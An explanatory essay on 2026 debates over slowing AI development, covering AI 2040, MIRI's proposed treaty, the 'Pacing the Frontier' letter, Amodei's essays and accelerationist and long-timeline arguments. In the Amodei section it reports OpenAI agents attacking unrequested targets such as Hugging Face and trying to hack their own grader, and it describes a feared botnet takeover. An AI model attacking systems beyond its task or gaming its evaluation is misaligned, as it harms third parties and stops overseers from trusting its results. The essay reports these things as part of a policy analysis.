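The AI Futures Project published a much longer-term plan in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Like *AI 2027*, it takes the form of a detailed scenario, but this time the authors describe what they think governments should do. Without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In the scenario it arrives in 2040, after roughly these steps:

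1. AI becomes a major issue in an American presidential campaign, and both candidates propose increasingly dramatic measures.
2. The United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", one in which each side can check that the other is complying. The authors want all the major powers to join the deal.
3. The governments set severe limits on AI progress and on the production of robots.
4. Companies in several countries go on improving their AI under these limits. A transition that might have taken one year takes about ten.
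5. The economy grows enormously, and a payment called the Citizen's Dividend spreads the gains across the population.
6. Developers build superintelligence in 2040.

Advocates of a delay hope the extra years will reduce several dangers. Besides loss of control, Axios' *First look* (2026) lists governments with too little time to make policy, power concentrated in a few companies and countries, and massive job losses. A company could meet Christiano's security condition and resume work without addressing the concentration of power or the job losses.

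The plan's proponents estimate that even with its limits in place, world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is about 70 percent a year, compared with the usual rate of around 3 percent. Much of their disagreement with the accelerationists is therefore about how to reach an extremely rich future, and how quickly.

The plan's politics are the hardest part to believe. One commenter on the announcement objected that the plan seems to assume American leaders will adopt the safety community's view of AI by 2028, including its view that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable. The commenter also asked why a government that alarmed wouldn't take over the AI companies. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo discussed how the United States and China might reach an agreement, and he too stressed that the plan is a proposal.

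The plan's timetable may also be too slow, given the group's own later forecasts. The plan assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, which leaves time for an election campaign and a treaty. By November, the group thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, before the next presidential election in November 2028. If the new forecast is right, governments would have to make the deal much earlier than in the scenario, or make it after AI has taken over AI research.

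### A halt whatever the date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence for now, and its case depends much less on forecasts. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would end in human extinction, so they can recommend the same policy without knowing whether the danger is two years away or twenty.

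Safety advocates' uncertainty about the date gives them a reason to hurry, because governments need years to negotiate a treaty and build a system of inspections. If governments start ten years too early, the world loses ten years of benefits from more advanced AI, but the advocates prefer that to starting one year too late, when a treaty would be useless.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, sets out what such a treaty might contain. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". One appendix contains draft text, and another sets out stages by which governments could build up to the agreement. The researchers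 concede that nobody will adopt it immediately and offer it as an end goal.

The plan in the MIRI draft would end when people meet a condition, which might happen in ten years or never. Plan A instead follows a schedule and predicts superintelligence at the end of it.

The case for a halt of that length depends almost entirely on how likely present methods are to fail. Someone who thinks extinction nearly certain will accept almost any sacrifice to avoid it. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, and thinks a few years of careful work could reduce it to 1 percent, has good reason to want those years but much less reason to give up decades of medical progress, especially if, as Amodei believes, AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

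### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Until the summer of 2026, most prominent calls for delay came from outside the leading AI companies. On 28 July, employees of those companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total soon reached 1,224. The signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

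The signers wanted the US government to back joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a narrower request than many headlines suggested, because they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, according to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

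They also gave no date. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress, and that there is a real risk of AI developing faster than people can understand or control it. A person could agree with all of this whether their median date for human-level AI is 2028 or 2040. The letter's modest claims probably help explain why so many senior people signed it and why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

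The signers wanted government help because companies and countries are competing with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down. Each still does better by racing, because it takes the lead if the other slows and avoids falling behind if the other races. Both therefore end up in the race they wanted to avoid. A rule binding both companies would solve the problem, as long as someone can check that they obey it. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

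### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. His second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance.

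The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He asks for three things:

1. Each leading AI company should give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
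2. AI companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

He doesn't ask companies to stop training models. His only specific timeline is 6 to 12 months for a dangerous swarm, which is a much lower threshold than human-level AI. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This implies that he expects those levels fairly soon, but he doesn't give a year.

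Timing matters more to Amodei's argument than to MIRI's, because he thinks a delay can come too early as well as too late. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so extra time would now be useful.

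Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay the same day. According to Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither statement included a limit on the rate of progress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the essay and that Washington dismissed it as a hoax.

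### Warning while racing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected within days that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his own company led the race. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He argued that people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power, and he didn't think the industry should police itself.

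The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a sharper attack in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers' evidence on the pledges includes Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

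The statement appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signers disagree about almost everything else in the dispute. They include MIRI's president Nate Soares, three leaders of the campaign group PauseAI and Gary Marcus. They also include two accelerationists, the programmer George Hotz and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. They could all sign because the statement gives no date and doesn't call for a slowdown. Safety advocates presumably object most to the racing, and accelerationists to the lobbying for regulation and the concentration of power. The list therefore shows broad distrust of Anthropic, but it can't be used to estimate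 how many people want a delay.

The charge also does little to weaken the argument for delay, because AI research is just as close to automation no matter who gives the warning. The charge is much more relevant to whether companies can be the ones to decide how fast AI is developed.

Amodei gave Anthropic's side at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He defends a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and competition pushes others to copy them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the whole field.

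He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Critics have little reason to rely on that assurance, because the company has just dropped a written commitment to pause.

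Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing on both capability and safety and drawing other companies into both races. He thinks that its safety practices are still badly inadequate, and that getting other companies to copy them therefore does little to make up for getting them to hurry. He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can lead on safety to some extent without leading on capability.

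Anthropic's new voluntary measures indicate how much it is willing to slow down. Parekh lists a delay of at least six weeks before it starts training its next model, the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and a pause in the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He describes Anthropic's steps as experiments and argues that six weeks is a long delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

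In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. Häggström now thinks it would have been fairer to say 85 instead of 50.

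Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. The proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would then add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait, so the law might provide nearly enough time by Amodei's standard. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add up to 12 weeks, less than a quarter of the one-year minimum.

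## The case for speed

Accelerationists agree that AI should be developed quickly but disagree about when it will reach human level. Some expect AI that could decide the contest between the United States and China, and want their own country to have it first. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, thinks fears of a sudden leap to superintelligence are overblown. The investor Marc Andreessen and the founders of effective accelerationism hardly mention dates. Two founders of Mechanize wrote in 2025 that automating the whole economy would probably take decades. Accelerationists therefore need different arguments for speed, some of which depend more on the date than others.

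### The race with China

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called on companies to slow down, reporters in Ireland asked President Donald Trump about the idea. He answered that America was ahead of China and ought to stay ahead, adding that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that winning would help to address the risks (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He accepted that there could be some "guardrails" but didn't describe any.

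The argument from rivalry runs roughly as follows:

1. The first country to have very powerful AI will gain a large and lasting military and economic advantage.
2. The United States is ahead of China, but not by so much that it can afford to stop.
3. China won't slow down just because the United States does.
4. An American slowdown would therefore hand the advantage to an authoritarian government, which would be worse for everyone than the risks of going fast.

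Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, makes the general claim that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals, "making everyone worse off".

This argument depends on powerful AI being close. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and China keeps its present pace. If the decisive technology is two years away, a one-year American pause would put China four months ahead, with little time for the Americans to catch up. If it is 25 years away, a pause in 2027 will probably matter much less than how many chips, power stations and engineers each country has in the 2040s. Trump gives no date, though Aschenbrenner did when he made the same case in 2024.

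The main objection is that a country can win the race and then lose control of what it has built. It might also lose its lead to theft, as Christiano fears. Trump replies that the danger isn't real. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 14 September, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. He can consistently believe that AI will decide the contest with China and never threaten its owners, because a very powerful system might do exactly as it was told. But his reply doesn't address the concerns of people such as Amodei, who fear both China and loss of control. The argument from rivalry counts against a delay longer than the American lead, but it is much weaker against a shorter delay or one that China also observes.

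Whether China would observe a slowdown is disputed. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, writes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" sets him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that China is promoting cooperation and objects to treating AI governance as a contest that China must not win. An accelerationist can reply that a country in second place has good reason to suggest that the country in first place slow down.

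The administration hasn't always put speed first. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. That same month, according to Garekar, the government used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The administration will evidently stop a particular model it sees as a threat to national security, but it won't slow the whole industry. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House, including Elon Musk, who had backed Amodei's essay two weeks earlier. Aronoff (2026), a critic, described the outcome in her title, *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*.

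### Sacks's terms for a slowdown

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has a more detailed position than Trump's. He told Anthropic and OpenAI on 13 September that they were welcome to slow down, but that they should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports two things that he refused:

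- **An antitrust waiver.** Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei had asked the government to let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking it. Sacks replied that they wanted to "form a cartel".
- **An approval regime.** Sacks doesn't want a government process for approving models to take the place of product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

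He argues that product liability already gives companies a selfish reason to be careful, since a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous claims. In a Bloomberg interview that ifeng Tech reported the next day, he agreed with Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies are responsible for the safety of their models. He also said he would accept narrow rules on transparency and outside audits, as long as the auditors were independent of the AI companies.

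Liability can deter harms that a company could pay for. A company as valuable as Amodei's might be able to pay for the damage from the botnet attack he fears. But if an AI overthrew the government, no court would be left to award damages. Liability also works slowly, because courts can take years to decide a case. Sacks's terms therefore make the most sense if AI causes smaller harms first and several years pass before any irreversible ones. If superintelligence came as soon as Christiano thinks it might, the first big lawsuit might not reach trial in time.

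Competition between the companies is a more immediate difficulty, and it is why the signers of the July letter wanted government help. A writer in Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The writer argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly.

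Sacks answers that Anthropic and OpenAI *are* the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence they can "agree not to build it". If he means that each should decide this for itself, the competitive pressure remains, and if he means that they should agree with each other, he is recommending the sort of arrangement they wanted the waiver for. The administration has not softened since. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration regards the request as an attempt to keep out competitors.

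Sacks has a point that companies can delay models without permission. Four days after Amodei's essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had named a model that would be delayed because of the essay. Anthropic later promised a short delay to its next model, and it did so without a waiver.

### Regulation as the nearer danger

In an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full, Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. He added that models couldn't set their own goals, and that people still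 had to give them detailed instructions and check the results.

Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power", in which officials and a dominant company used AI for censorship and control. Five American companies were then competing at the frontier, and he saw this competition as the best protection. On this view, heavy regulation is dangerous in itself, because established companies can afford to comply with rules that would keep newcomers out. Sacks accused Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, economists' term for an industry shaping regulation to its own advantage. He has also said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

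Andreessen argues from history against the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He thinks the principle would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire. His main example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which would have given the United States plentiful energy without carbon emissions, but the country never built them. Andreessen considers the restriction of nuclear power perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. This kind of caution is hard to judge fairly because reactor accidents get far more news coverage than the lost benefits of plants that were never built.

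This argument justifies speed only if dangerous AI is far off or will arrive gradually enough for governments to notice the danger and regulate then. Sacks's evidence from 2025 was evidence against one company getting far ahead of the rest, and it doesn't really establish either condition. If AI speeds up research at all the leading companies at once, their models can keep similar scores while the whole field accelerates.

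Critics also objected that Sacks had judged the question far too early. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* criticizes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, for calling the prospect of AGI any time soon "disproven". It compares this to dismissing, in February 2020, a warning about Covid from November 2019 because nobody you know has caught it. Events in 2026 have strengthened the objection. METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic suggests that the feedback loop Sacks saw no sign of has begun, and OpenAI's agents have chosen their own targets.

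Sacks had allowed for this, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". In January 2026 he worried that America could lose the race because of pessimism about AI (Fortune, *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*, 2026). By September he was describing the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, though a year earlier he had counted five strong competitors. He had relied on that competition to prevent the concentration of power he feared most. Its decline doesn't seem to have made him more worried about AI itself. In the same week he told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

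Neither Sacks nor Andreessen seems to have publicly put a date on human-level AI during 2026. On 1 January, Andreessen's investment firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation about his manifesto, under the label "Perennial". He hasn't made clear whether the year's events have changed his mind about timing.

On regulation, Kahn (2026) objects in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules. Andreessen would presumably point to nuclear power as an industry that didn't. Both can be right, and if they are, the design of the rules matters more than whether there are any.

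### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen's manifesto also contains the strongest moral claim in the accelerationist case. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. He believes AI can find cures and prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

The rest of his case is about economic growth, which he thinks has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he argues that only technology can keep growth going. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces, and the rest goes to everyone else. If that holds for AI, the public would lose far more from a delay than the AI companies would.

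The manifesto says almost nothing about when any of this will happen. Andreessen writes that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff", which sounds imminent but isn't a forecast. (Sacks used nearly the same word two years later for something he thought wasn't happening.)

The argument for speed doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. If slowing AI by a year delays every later cure by a year, some people will die waiting, whether the cures were due in 2030 or 2060. The date mainly affects who those people are, since many of them are already old or ill if it is early, and many are still children or not yet born if it is late. The argument does assume that progress in AI is what limits progress in medicine. If clinical trials take most of the time, delaying the most advanced models by a year might delay a new drug by only a few months.

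Fortune (2023) challenged the manifesto when it appeared, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. Accelerationists can answer the first question by saying that AI is, in Andreessen's phrase, a "universal problem solver". The general-purpose model that finds a drug may also write code for the next model, so limiting one use would limit the other. This is a fair argument against halting the most advanced models, though doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

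Andreessen says much less about the second point. He writes that he and his allies believe in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", but he doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Without that estimate, nobody can compare the number of people a delay would kill with the number it might save.

### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen took some of these ideas from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and he lists "Beff Jezos" first among the manifesto's "patron saints". Under that name, Guillaume Verdon had introduced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Two months later his newsletter published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from physics:

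1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Life is one such arrangement, and it spreads because copies of it capture more energy still.
2. Intelligence helps living things to find resources, so the same tendency favours it.
3. Companies, states and whole economies also compete for resources. Capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whatever makes best use of them.
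4. Competition works better when there is more variety. The *Notes* take this from Fisher's theorem in biology, by which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness.
5. Central control reduces variety, and regulators can't understand an economy well enough to steer it. People should therefore let markets find the uses of a new technology.

The hoped-for result is a "technocapital singularity", in which intelligence and economic growth keep driving each other upwards and eventually spread beyond Earth. The *Notes* give no date for it. The argument is about which direction civilisation should take, so it would be the same if the singularity were a thousand years away, and it gives little reason to hurry this year in particular.

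Steps 4 and 5 are a recognisable argument for free markets, and a reader can accept them without the physics. The argument from physics has a well-known gap, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to help it along. In a comment under the *Notes*, one reader made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body return its nutrients to the soil.

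The *Notes* also leave open whether people have a place in this future. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some in the movement hope that intelligence will move from human bodies into machines. This is the outcome safety advocates worry about, in which something more capable than people replaces them. The *Notes* reply that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, so consciousness at least will survive. There is little evidence for this prediction, and it wouldn't save people from being replaced even if it came true.

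A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* offers a better defence. He or she thinks the two sides differ mainly over whether markets make AI behave well on their own. Customers don't want software that acts against them, so companies that sell obedient AI should outsell the rest. This probably works for faults that customers can see and for as long as people control the money. Safety advocates mostly fear AI that hides its faults or no longer needs customers.

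### The argument from inevitability

The founders of Mechanize offer an argument for speed that doesn't depend on human-level AI being close. In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They count AI that fully replaces workers among those technologies, and conclude that a company can hasten it or leave it to others but can't prevent it.

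The founders give two kinds of evidence. The first is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. British and German engineers separately built jet engines in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were the normal pattern in science, though they should be rare if inventions depended mainly on individual genius or choice. The founders apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

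They also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had been out of contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

The obvious counterexamples are technologies that people have held back, such as nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons are a better test because they have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain also failed to keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries in the early 19th century, and American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Human cloning is harder for them to explain, but they answer that it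 would take decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

Accelerationists argue that full automation offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. On this view, companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved in the work will fall behind those that automate fully.

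Critics think people have more choice than the founders claim. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, calls the founders' view "technocalvinism" and objects that it excuses anyone who speeds up a harmful technology. It argues that people have steered technology before, and that they should look for an AI equivalent of renewable energy. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, also denies that AGI is inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it. The founders already grant that people can choose between substitutes, and wind and solar power are substitutes for other ways of making electricity. But they don't think AI that merely assists workers can be a substitute for AI that replaces them, because it will always take more human time.

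Their nuclear example is less convincing. More than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many others could have built them. Restraint greatly limited which countries have the weapons, even though it didn't prevent their invention.

The founders also concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Most safety advocates are asking for a delay, so they can accept nearly all of the argument. Even Plan A ends with superintelligence, and a fixed order of technologies wouldn't determine how many years pass between them. If models appear soon after the computing power to train them, as the GPT-4 example suggests, governments can delay them by limiting computing power.

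The later human-level AI arrives, the more plausible it is that restraint only changes who builds it. By 2040, many companies in several countries will probably have had time to reach the frontier, so a company that dropped out in 2026 will have made little difference. But if superintelligence is a year or two away and Sacks is right that only two companies are at the frontier, those two could delay it by at least as long as everyone else needs to catch up.

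To argue for speed, the founders need a premise beyond inevitability, that full automation will be good enough to be worth having sooner. They mention medical cures, longer lives, an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who largely agrees that technology shapes society, observes that the founders give this part "a paragraph and a half" and no evidence. The premise also makes their case for hurrying the same as Andreessen's, though they disagree with him about whether anyone has a choice. His manifesto ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who writes that the future is "open, not predetermined".

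## The case that full automation is decades away

Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who think full automation is inevitable, has also written one of the most detailed arguments that it will take decades. His argument is mainly about how much money and computing power full automation would need. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a similarly long wait because organisations take a long time to change the way they work.

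### Erdil's estimate

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. Remote work means jobs that people can do from home, which account for about 46 percent of American wages.

He begins by asking which trend a forecaster should extend. AI has come a long way in five years, but no benchmark measures how much of the distance to automating every remote job that covers. He settles on Nvidia's revenue, because the company reports it every quarter and sells chips to much of the industry. He then estimates how high AI revenue would be if AI did all remote work:

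- Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, so the jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year.
- The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide.
- Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowers the figure to $20 trillion.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially at its long-run rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 revenue had grown linearly, by about $80 billion a year, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years. Erdil thinks the linear projection is far too pessimistic. He expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles.

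Even that slowdown causes a long delay. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. At a steady pace, all seven take seven years, but if each takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, they take about 26. Erdil cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

The $20 trillion threshold may be too high, though. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the price of a task tends to fall sharply once machines can do it. AI could therefore do all remote work while bringing in much less revenue than people once earned for it, and full automation would then arrive earlier on Erdil's curve.

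The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. In April 2025, Erdil put the whole AI industry's revenue at low tens of billions of dollars a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, by Benjamin Todd's count. Erdil's essay implied a median date of about 2045 for automating remote work, and he now gives 2040 for full automation. He also assumed that AI probably wouldn't accelerate its own development if the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. He gave such a speed-up, at tenfold, about a 10 percent chance over the next decade.

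### What machines still find hard

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many tasks people find hard, such as long multiplication, are easy for computers, while tasks a small child can do, such as picking up an unfamiliar toy, are hard for them. The usual explanation is that animals' ability to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to do arithmetic has had almost no time to evolve.

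Erdil uses the paradox to argue that AI's speed advantage will shrink as it takes on more of what people do. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the sort of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. The last jobs AI learns to do may therefore need a lot of computing power for each worker it replaces.

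He guesses that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He puts a brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched only about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years they will match about ten times as many brains as there are people alive. This calculation is very rough. It also uses a high threshold for automating remote work, since most people don't have a job they could do from home.

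Kelly and colleagues at Google tested a related weakness in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had got wrong. They gave it to 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

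The researchers picked questions likely to cause errors, so the test doesn't measure how often AI fails at ordinary office work. But small error rates matter in long jobs. If an AI gets each step of a 50-step job right 98 percent of the time, it will complete the job without a mistake only 36 percent of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

Narayanan's research group at Princeton University has measured reliability separately from accuracy, and he described the results in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* Suppose two AI agents each score 70 percent on a benchmark. One always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company can use it for those. The other fails unpredictably on 30 percent of tasks, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between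 the two.

The group scored agents on whether they give consistent results, cope with small changes in their surroundings, and can tell when they have failed, and on how much damage their failures do. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

AI also learns poorly on the job. A new employee who makes a mistake usually remembers the correction, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model depends on the notes and instructions it gets for each task. Narayanan adds that people can sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it, which he says today's AI can't do. He offers this as a hypothesis from his reading in cognitive science and says it needs testing.

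### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their main argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Methods can improve very quickly while product development and adoption lag behind.

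Their best example is the electric factory. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they gave up the central power source, rearranged the building around the production line, and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. This took until about 40 years after Edison's first power station opened.

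They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so no model can learn it by reading. Developers may have to work out each industry's needs separately, and sometimes each company's. Mistakes in the real world can also do serious harm, which limits learning by trial and error. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times.

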